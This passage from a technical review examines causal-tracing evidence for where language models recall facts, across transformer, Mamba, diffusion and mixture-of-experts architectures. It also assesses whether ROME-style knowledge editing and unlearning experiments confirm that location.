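Papers use different names for roughly the same region. Meng and colleagues attribute recall to middle-layer MLPs, Choe and colleagues refer to MLPs in the early layers, and Park and Jo use "early-to-mid". *PRISM Edit* (2026), which traced facts that change over time in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, describes the standard site as the early MLP layers.

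Much of the disagreement is about where early layers end and middle layers begin. Dividing GPT-2 XL into thirds puts the hidden-state peak at layer 15 in the lower third and the MLP peak at layer 17 in the middle third, although both come from the same experiment. Dividing it into halves makes both early. In a 28-layer model, layer 7 is a quarter of the way up and counts as early under either division.

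The term "early site" adds to the confusion. Meng and colleagues used it to contrast with the late site at the end of the prompt, not to place the relevant MLPs in the first few layers. Results also depend on the type of intervention, since knockout tends to highlight lower layers than restoration does. When two papers appear to disagree about "early" and "middle", comparing their layer numbers, total layers and types of intervention is more useful than comparing the labels.

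### Which sizes researchers have not traced

GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, is the largest model in these replications, and its trace dates from 2022. The largest models in Choe and colleagues' study have 14 billion parameters, and most other recent traces use models with 7 to 9 billion. No factual trace of a dense transformer with more than 20 billion parameters appears to have been published by late 2026. (A dense model uses all its weights for every token.)

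Computation is one limit on tracing larger models. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) limited its traces to 100 samples because tracing 50 took about 12 hours in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The computation required rises with both the number of layers and the number of parameters. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, a seven-token prompt has 560 hidden states to restore, compared with 336 in GPT-2 XL. If the computation per run is proportional to the number of parameters, tracing that prompt would take about 78 times as much computation as in GPT-2 XL.

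That is expensive, but a well-funded group could afford it, especially with fewer facts or fewer draws of noise. Fierro and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and 12 hours per language on newer hardware. For models with private weights, the obstacle is access, because tracing requires recording and overwriting internal activations.

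## Replications in Mamba, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

Researchers first found the early site in transformers that process text from left to right and have one MLP in each layer. Mamba has no MLPs, diffusion language models use the words on both sides of each token, and mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with a set of alternative MLPs. Causal traces of Mamba and diffusion models show an early site at the subject's name, though it differs in some ways from the one in GPT-2 XL. The mixture-of-experts evidence covers only the end of the prompt.

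### Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network. It carries information forward in a running state that it updates at every token, whereas attention looks back at all the earlier tokens directly. Each layer is a single Mamba block, which replaces both attention and the MLP:

$$h_{i,l} = h_{i,l-1} + o_{i,l}, \qquad o_{i,l} = W_o\left(s_{i,l} \otimes g_{i,l}\right)$$

The vector $s$ comes from a short convolution followed by the running state and brings in information from earlier tokens, as attention does. The vector $g$ is a gate computed from the token's own hidden state, as an MLP's output is. The block multiplies the two entry by entry ($\otimes$), and the matrix $W_o$ turns the product into an update to the hidden state. The closest counterparts to an MLP, though neither is exact, are the gate, because it takes in only one token, and $W_o$, because it writes to the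 hidden state as $W_{proj}$ does in a transformer.

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced Mamba-2.8b with token replacement. When they restored whole hidden states, both sites appeared in the usual places. They then restored each part of the block in windows of ten layers:

| Restored output | Last subject token, early to middle layers | Last prompt token, later layers |
|---|---|---|
| $s$, from earlier tokens | Weak | Strong |
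| $g$, the gate | Weak | Weaker still |
| $o$, the whole block | Strong | Strong |

The $s$ outputs therefore behave like attention in GPT-2 XL. Mamba has an early site, but no part of its block has a strong effect only there, unlike the MLPs in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

They looked for one by severing, freezing each of the three outputs at the last subject token. Freezing any of them greatly reduced the effect of restoring states before about layer 27. Freezing $o$ reduced it the most, followed by $g$ and then $s$. They took this as a sign that $W_o$ is important, but freezing $o$ also freezes the contributions of $s$ and $g$, so one would expect it to have the largest effect anyway.

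They also subtracted the separate effects of $s$ and $g$ from the effect of $o$. A large effect remained at the early site but not at the late one, and they attributed it to $W_o$. There is another explanation. Write $\Delta$ for the clean value minus the corrupted value and an asterisk for the corrupted value. Restoring both vectors in one block changes their product by

$$\Delta(s \otimes g) = \Delta s \otimes g^* + s^* \otimes \Delta g + \Delta s \otimes \Delta g$$

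Restoring $s$ alone gives the first term, and restoring $g$ alone gives the second. The third appears only when both are restored, so the remainder may come from the interaction between the two paths. $W_o$ is the same matrix in every run. If so, Mamba's early site depends on combining information from earlier tokens with the token's own vector, two functions that a transformer divides between attention and the MLP.

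Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME to insert new facts through each of the block's three main matrices: $W_o$, the gate's matrix, and the matrix that feeds $s$. Edits to each matrix worked over a range of early to middle layers, and edits to $W_o$ worked best overall.

### How information leaves the subject in Mamba

In Mamba, up to about layer 46, restoring hidden states had strong effects only at the last subject token. After that, restoring the state at the last prompt token (the late site) recovered the whole effect. This shift was more abrupt than in Pythia.

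A knockout experiment on 700 facts supports this timing. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced what a token sends to all later tokens with an average value, ten layers at a time. Blocking the subject tokens hurt the prediction most in the early layers, where the model presumably assembles the name, and in layers 43 to 48, where the late site takes over. Blocking only the last subject token hurt the prediction most around layers 20 and 21. The researchers suggest that Mamba needs to have recognised the whole name by then.

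Their method can't isolate the connection from one token to another. The convolution mixes each token with its neighbours, so a blocked token's information can leak through the tokens just after it. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, nevertheless blocked single connections by zeroing the corresponding entry in an attention-like description of the running state. They compared GPT-2 with Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba on 672 CounterFact facts that all their main models answered correctly. In every model, blocking the path from the subject to the last prompt token lowered the answer's probability most when done in layers somewhat past the middle.

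GPT-2 depended on the path from the relation words in the very early layers, but the Mamba models depended on it only in later ones. Sen Sharma and colleagues, however, had found that blocking the non-subject tokens in early to middle layers cut the answer's probability by up to 50%. The two findings are compatible because Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked what those tokens send to every later token, including other relation words. The relation words may exchange information early and pass it to the last token later.

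When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's path to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They have no explanation for this. The result is a reason for caution about knockouts in Mamba, because blocking a path can evidently change the output for reasons other than lost information.

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the early site comes from left-to-right prediction rather than from a particular architecture. A model that processes text from left to right can't recognise the subject until the end of its name, and all later tokens can then use the result. If this is why the last subject token matters, there is less reason to expect the same pattern in a bidirectional model.

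### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the tokens on both sides. It generates text by starting with a row of mask tokens and filling in some of them at each denoising step. LLaDA and Dream, the two models that researchers have traced most, are transformers with ordinary MLPs, so causal tracing can target their MLPs directly. But attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state at "le" can depend on "is in downtown", and the state at "Space" can depend on "Needle".

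Park and Jo compared LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has the same depth and about the same number of parameters. They also compared Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights Dream's developers used as a starting point. For the diffusion models, they added eight mask tokens after the prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first mask token in a single forward pass.

All four models had the same two sites, with MLPs dominating the early one and attention the late one. Dream also had Qwen's secondary early-attention effect, which it probably inherited. But inheritance can't explain the early site in LLaDA, because its developers trained it from scratch. A model therefore doesn't need left-to-right prediction to have an early MLP site at the last subject token.

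The peaks were lower and more spread out in the diffusion models. To check whether lower confidence explained this, Park and Jo grouped facts by the clean probability of the answer. The table gives the highest average recovery at the early site for four of their nine groups, as a percentage of the probability lost to corruption:

| Clean probability | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
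|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 68 | 20 | 74 | 46 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

The diffusion model had the lower peak in every group. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% of LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Confidence therefore doesn't account for the gap, although the models in each pair may have been tested on somewhat different facts.

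Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. That is plausible, but restoring the state at a single token may also work less well when attention is bidirectional. In LLaMA, only the tokens before "le" can feed corrupted information back into its restored state, whereas in LLaDA the later tokens can too, because they also carry information from the corrupted name. The same amount of recall at "le" could then produce a lower peak.

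Park and Jo ranked layer windows by multiplying each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. This ranking closely matched the one from tracing, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. The agreement is useful because integrated gradients had failed to pick out the early site in GPT-2 XL. However, averaging over overlapping ten-layer windows smooths both curves and probably raises the correlation.

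### Whether the last token of the name is special

Park and Jo also traced three more pairs of models. Five of these six models peaked at the last subject token. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model with 355 million parameters initialized from GPT-2 Medium, which peaked at the first subject token. Fierro and colleagues had seen something similar in mT5, whose encoder also attends in both directions. Two-way attention seems to allow the peak to move within the subject, but in most of the diffusion models it stayed at the last token.

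Park and Jo then varied the position at which they edited facts, using a version of MEMIT adapted to masked input. The table gives the share of edits that made each of the additional diffusion models produce the new answer:

| Edited position | LLaDA-1.5-8B | DiffuLLaMA-7B | DiffuGPT-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subject token | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| Last subject token | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| First token after the subject | 41% | 33% | 65% |
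| Answer position | 52% | 0% | 25% |

LLaDA-8B and Dream followed the same general pattern. Results were best at the last subject token and good at the first, but fell sharply after the subject. In DiffuGPT-m, however, the best position for editing was not where the trace peaked.

The best layers for editing didn't always match the layers that causal tracing identified. In LLaDA, editing success and tracing effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had declined.

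### Layer-by-layer traces of LLaDA

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, an October 2026 study, at first seems to contradict this account of LLaDA-8B. Restoring ten layers at a time at the subject tokens gave an early peak in layers 0 to 8 and a second in layers 18 to 25, with MLPs dominating both. But when the researchers tested one layer at a time, only attention in layer 0, the first layer, stood out. The table gives the fraction of the lost probability that each restoration recovered:

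| Restored at the subject tokens | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| Any single MLP | At most about 0.03 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 together | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

If the eight MLPs in layers 1 to 8 acted independently, their effects would add up to at most about 0.24. Together they recovered 0.781, more than three times as much. The window and single-layer results are therefore compatible, because the MLPs together are sufficient for most of the recovery even though each has little effect alone. Some of the joint effect may arise because windows overwrite damaged outputs, which inflates peaks.

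Layer-0 attention also has an advantage in a single-layer test. When researchers restore it, all the later MLPs at the subject can respond to the cleaner input, and their responses count towards its effect. Restoring only the layer-5 MLP adds its clean output to a vector that is still mostly corrupted. Layer-0 attention can therefore have a large effect even if MLPs do much of the recall, as long as those MLPs depend on what attention supplies.

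The October study also helps explain the low peaks that Park and Jo found. Park and Jo restored one subject token at a time and recovered at most about half of the lost probability in LLaDA. The October study restored the early layers at all the subject tokens and recovered nearly all of it, which suggests that LLaDA spreads the relevant information over the whole name. The comparison isn't exact, because Park and Jo corrupted the subject with noise, while the October study replaced it with mask tokens.

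Park and Jo didn't report notable early attention in LLaDA, perhaps because windows favour the MLPs so strongly. On 550 prompts in the October study, restoring the attention outputs of every layer recovered at most 0.389, while restoring only the MLP outputs in layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.917.

The second peak probably reflects later layers passing on what the early ones produced, rather than another place where the model looks up facts. When the researchers restored the early layers but held the states in layers 18 to 25 at their corrupted values, recovery fell from 0.946 to 0.019. Restoring the later layers while blocking the early ones still recovered everything, since the later states already contained the result.

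### What the first attention layer contributes

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* proposes that layer-0 attention adds the wording of the relation to the subject's hidden states, and that the early MLPs then use the combination to look up the fact. The researchers kept 84% of the attention effect when they let the subject tokens attend only to the relation words in that layer, compared with 21% when they let the subject tokens attend only to one another.

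The 84% should be interpreted cautiously because the relation words enter layer 0 with the same embeddings in the clean and corrupted runs. On these connections, the runs can differ only in how strongly each subject token attends to each relation word, so any information about the subject must be in those attention weights. The study doesn't explain how the weights could identify the subject. The result supports the idea that the relation affects the subject's state early, but the details of the lookup remain unclear.

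The early MLP site also moved when the researchers reversed the question for 156 facts, keeping the object visible and having LLaDA fill in the subject. The effect then appeared at the object's tokens, with a recovery of about 0.9, and layer-0 attention was again prominent there. In LLaDA, the early site seems to be at the tokens of whichever entity the prompt provides. In CounterFact prompts for GPT models, that entity is always the subject.

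The study also edited facts at different token positions in LLaDA. On 1,000 held-out facts, edits at the first subject token worked for 97.5% of the original prompts, compared with 98.2% for edits at the last. Every token of the name is usable, but edits at the last one generalise better, working for 82.1% of paraphrases compared with 67.6% at the first.

### A trace over denoising steps

A third study of LLaDA reached a different conclusion about the MLPs. In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) restored activations at one layer and one denoising step at a time. Restoring whole hidden states had the largest effect, concentrated in layers 8 to 19 at steps 1 and 2 (numbered from 0 to 7). Restoring only the MLP or attention output had a much smaller effect. Yao and colleagues say that the early MLP site known from GPT models disappears in diffusion models.

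Their experiment is weak evidence for that claim. It averages over eight facts, all from invented author biographies. They also restored one layer at a time, and restoring a single MLP has a small effect in GPT-2 XL and in the October study of LLaDA too. A hidden state, by contrast, includes the output of every MLP before it, so an effect in layers 8 to 19 could come from earlier MLPs.

They also measured a different quantity, the change in the answer's log-probability at later denoising steps, and they added the noise to the subject again at every step. A restored activation can therefore affect the score only by changing which tokens the model reveals in the meantime. This is reasonable for studying how generation unfolds, but it doesn't directly test where a single pass through the model recalls a fact.

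### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts. A small module called a router selects a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. In a causal trace, researchers can treat this sum as the MLP output and restore all of it or just one expert's share.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, from June 2026, covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which has 32 layers and uses 2 of 8. The researchers restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so they tested the late site but not the early site.

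They used 256 facts per model, chose layers and experts on half of them, and measured the effects on the other half. The measure was the gain in logit difference between the true object and CounterFact's false one:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected layer | 44 | 19 |
| Gain from restoring the layer's whole expert output | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring one selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
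| Selected expert's gain minus that of other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of the layer's gain. Its effect was specific to the fact, since copying in its contribution from a prompt about a different fact slightly lowered the score. But the router selected it for 116 of the 128 test prompts, so it isn't simply a store for particular facts. Its advantage over an expert of similar router weight fell from 0.459 to 0.188 when the researchers scaled the two contributions to the same length, so part of that advantage came from the size of its output. Restoring expert 69's contribution never made the correct answer the model's top prediction.

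In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one. The pair that the router chose in the clean run did better than other pairs, by 0.303 on average. That comparison favors the clean pair, because many of the other pairs include at least one expert that the router selected in neither run and that therefore contributes nothing. A fairer test, on the 70 prompts where noise changed the router's choice, compared the clean pair only with other pairs of experts active in either run. The clean pair still did better, by 0.176. The effect in Mixtral therefore seems to depend on the combination of experts rather than on one of them.

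The two models differ in training data, tokenizer and the facts tested, so the number of experts may not be the reason for the contrast. The researchers also measured contributions with routing fixed, so the router couldn't choose a replacement when they removed an expert's output.

A test of the early site would restore expert outputs at the last subject token, probably over several layers at once. Noise on the subject's name can change which experts the router selects there, so restoring the clean outputs would reverse changes in both the choice of experts and what they compute. To separate the two effects, researchers could first force the corrupted run to use the clean run's experts, then measure how much more the answer's probability recovers when they restore the outputs.

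## Whether editing experiments confirm the location

Because causal tracing leaves the weights unchanged, Meng and colleagues used editing experiments to test whether the traced MLPs store facts. Their argument has four steps:

1. Traces show that middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact.
2. If the weights of those MLPs store the fact, editing them should change the fact more successfully than editing other weights.
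3. Edits do work best there.
4. Therefore, those weights store the fact.

Successful edits support step 4 only if edits would do worse in places that don't store the fact. Step 3 could mean either that edits work best, on average, in the region where the average trace peaks, or that each fact is easiest to change at the layer where its own trace peaks. Meng and colleagues found a match when they tested the first version, but Hase and colleagues found none when they tested the second.

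### How ROME changes a fact

ROME treats the matrix $W_{proj}$ of a single MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the expanded vector inside the MLP at one token, and the value is the MLP's output. Suppose an editor wants GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME runs the model on the name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and averages the expanded vectors at the name's last token, "le", to get the key $k_*$. It then searches for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

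Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, which makes it a rank-one update. For any other key $k$, the MLP's output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

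The fraction equals one for the Space Needle's key and is close to zero for keys that have little in common with it, so most other subjects should be unaffected.

No step in this procedure finds or deletes the old fact. The procedure searches for any vector $v_*$ that produces "Paris", whatever the other layers contribute. If the model stores "Seattle" elsewhere, a strong enough $v_*$ can still outweigh it.

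### The sweep over layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues tested ROME at each combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. They measured whether an edit carried over to paraphrases (generalization) and whether it left facts about related subjects unchanged (specificity). Edits worked best at the last subject token. Both measures peaked there in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens did poorly on one measure or both. The best region for editing therefore matched the early site in the average trace.

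Left-to-right attention partly explains the match in token position. A key taken at "Space" can't distinguish the Space Needle from the Space Shuttle, so an edit there should spill over to other subjects even if the model stores the fact somewhere else. The match in layers is less predictable, so it is better evidence.

In a larger test on 7,500 CounterFact records, the edited model preferred the new object to the old one in 100.0% of cases and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about related subjects, it still preferred the correct object 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on related subjects. The edits also affected free text. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister.

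One middle-layer MLP can evidently hold a new fact in a form that the rest of the model uses flexibly. Meng and colleagues went further and took the sweep as confirmation that the model's original facts are stored in the same modules. That inference holds only if edits work less well where the fact isn't stored.

### Individual facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues tested this premise on their sample of 652 facts. They traced each fact in GPT-J, then used ROME to replace it with a false one. They repeated the edit at nine layers ranging from 1 to 28, including layer 6, the default for this model. ROME and MEMIT succeed when they edit layers 4 to 9, but the traces of many facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

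Their main measure was the rewrite score, which compares the rise in the false answer's probability with the largest rise possible:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

Facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to change there, with a correlation of −0.13. They should have been easier to change if traces identified the best place to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

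ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the tracing effect had little variation left to explain. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the average score at that last layer, layer 28, was close to zero. This failure was almost bound to happen, because ROME writes its new value at the last subject token, and no attention remains after the final layer to carry that value to the end of the prompt. The 94.7% therefore mostly reflects the failure at this one layer. It doesn't mean that the choice between, say, layers 5 and 13 matters much for this score.

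The correlation of −0.13 deserves little weight for a similar reason. The average score at layer 6 was 99%, so scores hardly differed between facts. With Meng and colleagues' original, unscaled measures, the correlation was −0.006.

The other measures of success are more informative because they leave more room for differences between facts. The table gives the percentage of variance explained for ROME:

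| Measure of success | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Score on paraphrases | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Score on related subjects | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

Tracing adds most for paraphrases, at 2.4 percentage points. Even that result doesn't imply that stronger traces go with better edits, because the regression was set up so that the relationship could be positive at some layers and negative at others. For the average of the three scores, it was somewhat negative at most layers. The ceiling in the rewrite score therefore makes the headline numbers weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that tracing is a good guide to editing.

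Hase and colleagues found much the same result with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, ten-layer windows instead of five-layer ones, and tracing effects measured only at the last subject token. They also replaced tracing with a knockout that set MLP outputs at the subject to zero, but the knockout didn't predict editing success either.

### Why the averages agreed

Average tracing and editing results can peak at the same layer even when the results for individual facts are unrelated. Suppose three facts have traces that peak at layers 3, 6 and 9, and all three are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average trace and the average editing curve are both centred on layer 6. But someone who used each fact's trace to decide where to edit it would choose the wrong layer for two of the three facts.

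The best layer for editing could be similar for most facts for reasons unrelated to where the facts are stored. An edit needs a key that identifies the whole name, so the layers below the edited layer must already have combined the name's tokens. There must also be enough layers above the edited layer to process the new value and carry it to the end of the prompt. Both requirements favour the lower and middle layers, whichever fact is being edited.

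Noise in the traces may also play a part, since an unreliable measurement can't correlate strongly with anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* showed that the peak for a single fact can move when only the wording changes. Hase and colleagues partly addressed a related worry, that most facts have effects spread across too many layers for the choice of layer to matter. They tested the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing still added only 0.2 points. That check doesn't rule out the wording problem, though, because even a sharp peak could move when the prompt is reworded.

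### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Editing replaces a fact while causal tracing restores one, so Hase and colleagues tried four tasks that are closer to causal tracing in some respect. One of their prompts is about which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in, and GPT-J should complete it with "Spain". The original task, which they call Error Injection, changes the answer to "Sweden". They used ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five. The last two columns show how much of the variance in rewrite score, in percentage points, tracing explained beyond the choice of layer.

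| Task | Aim of the edit | Fine-tuning (one layer, five layers) | ROME, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy | 0.0, 0.1 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.0, 1.1 | 0.0, 0.1 |
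| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even though the subject is noisy | 2.7, 3.2 | 0.3, 0.9 |

Tracing was no more useful for Fact Erasure than for replacing facts. This is the most surprising failure, because one might expect that deleting an old fact requires finding it, even if a new one could go almost anywhere.

Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is the editing task closest to tracing because it starts from the same damaged input and tries to recover the same answer. It showed the clearest positive relationship between tracing effect and editing success, but only with fine-tuning. When five layers were fine-tuned, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 66.6%. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy subject, since neither the choice of answer nor the direction of the change made such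 a difference in the other tasks.

That explanation fits the two procedures, since a restored activation and a successful Fact Forcing edit both supply information that the noise removed. They are therefore more likely to help at the same layers, and this relationship could hold even if the edited weights never stored the fact.

### What a successful edit is evidence of

Hase and colleagues conclude that where a model carries a fact during a run is a different question from where best to edit it. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates over five or ten other layers, earlier or later.

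They see a difficulty with this idea, because later layers depend on receiving suitable input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues to show that swapping layers arbitrarily does great harm. The same study inspired the conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable, and the paper that makes this conjecture cites it to show that swapping layers does little harm. The two readings are compatible if only nearby layers can be swapped, but then the study gives little support to the idea that a fact could go anywhere in a wide range of layers.

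Hase and colleagues also concede that tracing has been useful. It helped reveal the role of MLP outputs at the last subject token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence than the existing comparison of tokens, which relies on averages.

Wang and Veitch (2025) raise a broader challenge in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. An earlier method had used probing to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then steered the model by adding a fixed vector to their outputs. When Wang and Veitch tried this on 16 random sets of heads, the selected heads did far better, which looked like strong evidence for the location. But when they trained the best intervention they could find for each set, random heads worked about as well as the selected ones, and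 nearly as well as training without a restriction to particular heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each enough on their own.

Their experiment involves neither facts nor MLPs, so it doesn't directly test the early site, but its lesson about method is relevant. An intervention may fail at a location only because it is crude, and a well-optimized one may succeed because a network can produce a given output in many ways. ROME also optimizes its value vector for the desired answer, so its success at one layer is weak evidence for that location unless an equally good edit fails elsewhere.

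This reasoning limits what Hase and colleagues' result can refute. If an editor can change a fact from layers that don't store it, then a successful edit at layer 6 or layer 13 doesn't show whether layer 6 stores the fact. The result removes a major argument that the traced MLPs store facts, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored elsewhere. It also doesn't affect the tracing and severing results, because those concern activations. It most weakens the claim that the peak in a single fact's trace marks the layer an editor should change.

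### Choosing layers in newer models

Later editing methods differ in whether they use tracing. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up research has confirmed the weak link between tracing and editing in more models, and it proposes choosing layers from gradients instead. *Moir* (2026) traces each model and edits the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect. The peak was at layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 11 in OLMo2-7B. In Qwen3, it moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. This training seems unlikely to have moved the model's factual knowledge up six layers. A simpler explanation is that it changed how the model uses the information, which would be another reason not to assume that a peak marks where facts are stored.

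Direct comparisons give mixed results. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma3, which accepts images as well as text. Edits succeeded in 95.2% of cases at the layers chosen by tracing, 94.8% at the last three layers, and 96.0% at layers chosen separately for each input. On more detailed tests, edits at the traced layers did better than edits at the last three layers on generalization (75.0% to 70.9%) but worse on specificity (17.4% to 19.8%).

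*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to tracing. Word positions and layers with larger average tracing effects also gave better edits, and for text the last subject word was a better target than the first. But Hase and colleagues had shown that averages can agree in this way even when tracing effects and edit success are unrelated for individual facts. Park and Jo also found that the averages matched closely across layers in one diffusion model but only weakly in another.

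Tracing can give a reasonable default range of layers to edit in a model, but trying edits at several layers is a more direct way to choose one.

### Removing facts

Removing a fact might seem a better test of where it is stored than replacing it, because a new answer can hide the old fact without erasing it. Researchers call this task unlearning. A removed fact should be unrecoverable, so they often test whether rephrasing the question or briefly retraining the model brings it back.

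Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used such checks in *Mechanistic Unlearning* to argue that location does matter. They fine-tuned only selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to edit facts about which sport an athlete plays. They chose one set of parts by causal tracing. Another set, which they call the fact-lookup MLPs, consisted of the MLPs in the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the athlete's sport rose quickly, from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8.

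Both kinds of edit worked on the original wording, but edits to the traced components did worse on harder tests. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits to the traced components, compared with about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup MLPs. They also tried to make a model forget every basketball player's sport. The model still answered 84.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly after edits to the traced components, compared with 19.6% after unrestricted fine-tuning and 11.0% after edits to the fact-lookup MLPs.

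These results count against their version of tracing but in favour of the region central to Meng and colleagues' hypothesis. Tracing often selected MLPs in later layers, which seem to help extract an answer the model has already retrieved. The fact-lookup MLPs are in the early layers, where previous work had found that the subject's hidden state gains related information. An edit there can stop that information from entering the hidden state, however the question is phrased. The size of the advantage varied, though. In the retraining test, unrestricted fine-tuning and even random selections were competitive, and on CounterFact retraining recovered at most 7% whichever parts the researchers had edited.

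None of these experiments can check whether a location is correct, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on facts about invented authors, and updated only a random 10% of the MLP value vectors when training on the facts they would later remove. Then they tried to remove those facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

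The correct location gave no reliable advantage. With one common method on Llama, the score for balancing forgetting against retention was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the others. Across four methods and both models, no difference was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues also trained the vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, and the wrong vectors did this about as well as the correct ones.

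This is the clearest evidence against step 2 of the original argument, because the facts were in known weights and editing those weights still worked no better than editing others. But both sets of vectors were scattered over the whole network, so the experiment shows that an editor doesn't need the exact vectors but doesn't show that early and late layers are equally good.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They planted invented people's personal details in known weights of 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, then applied existing unlearning methods. They scored each method by the probability that a planted weight showed more sign of editing than a weight outside the planted set, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A method given the locations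 of the planted weights scored 0.915.

After further training on other people's details, the informed method also leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, it was no more resistant to recovery than the best existing method, which had barely targeted the right weights.

The conflict with Lee and colleagues may come partly from the tests. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to bring the facts back. Lee and colleagues also kept the unlearning method fixed and varied only the location, whereas the informed method in *LACUNA* used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with, so its advantage can't be attributed to location alone. Neither study tests the early site directly, because the researchers chose where to put the facts.

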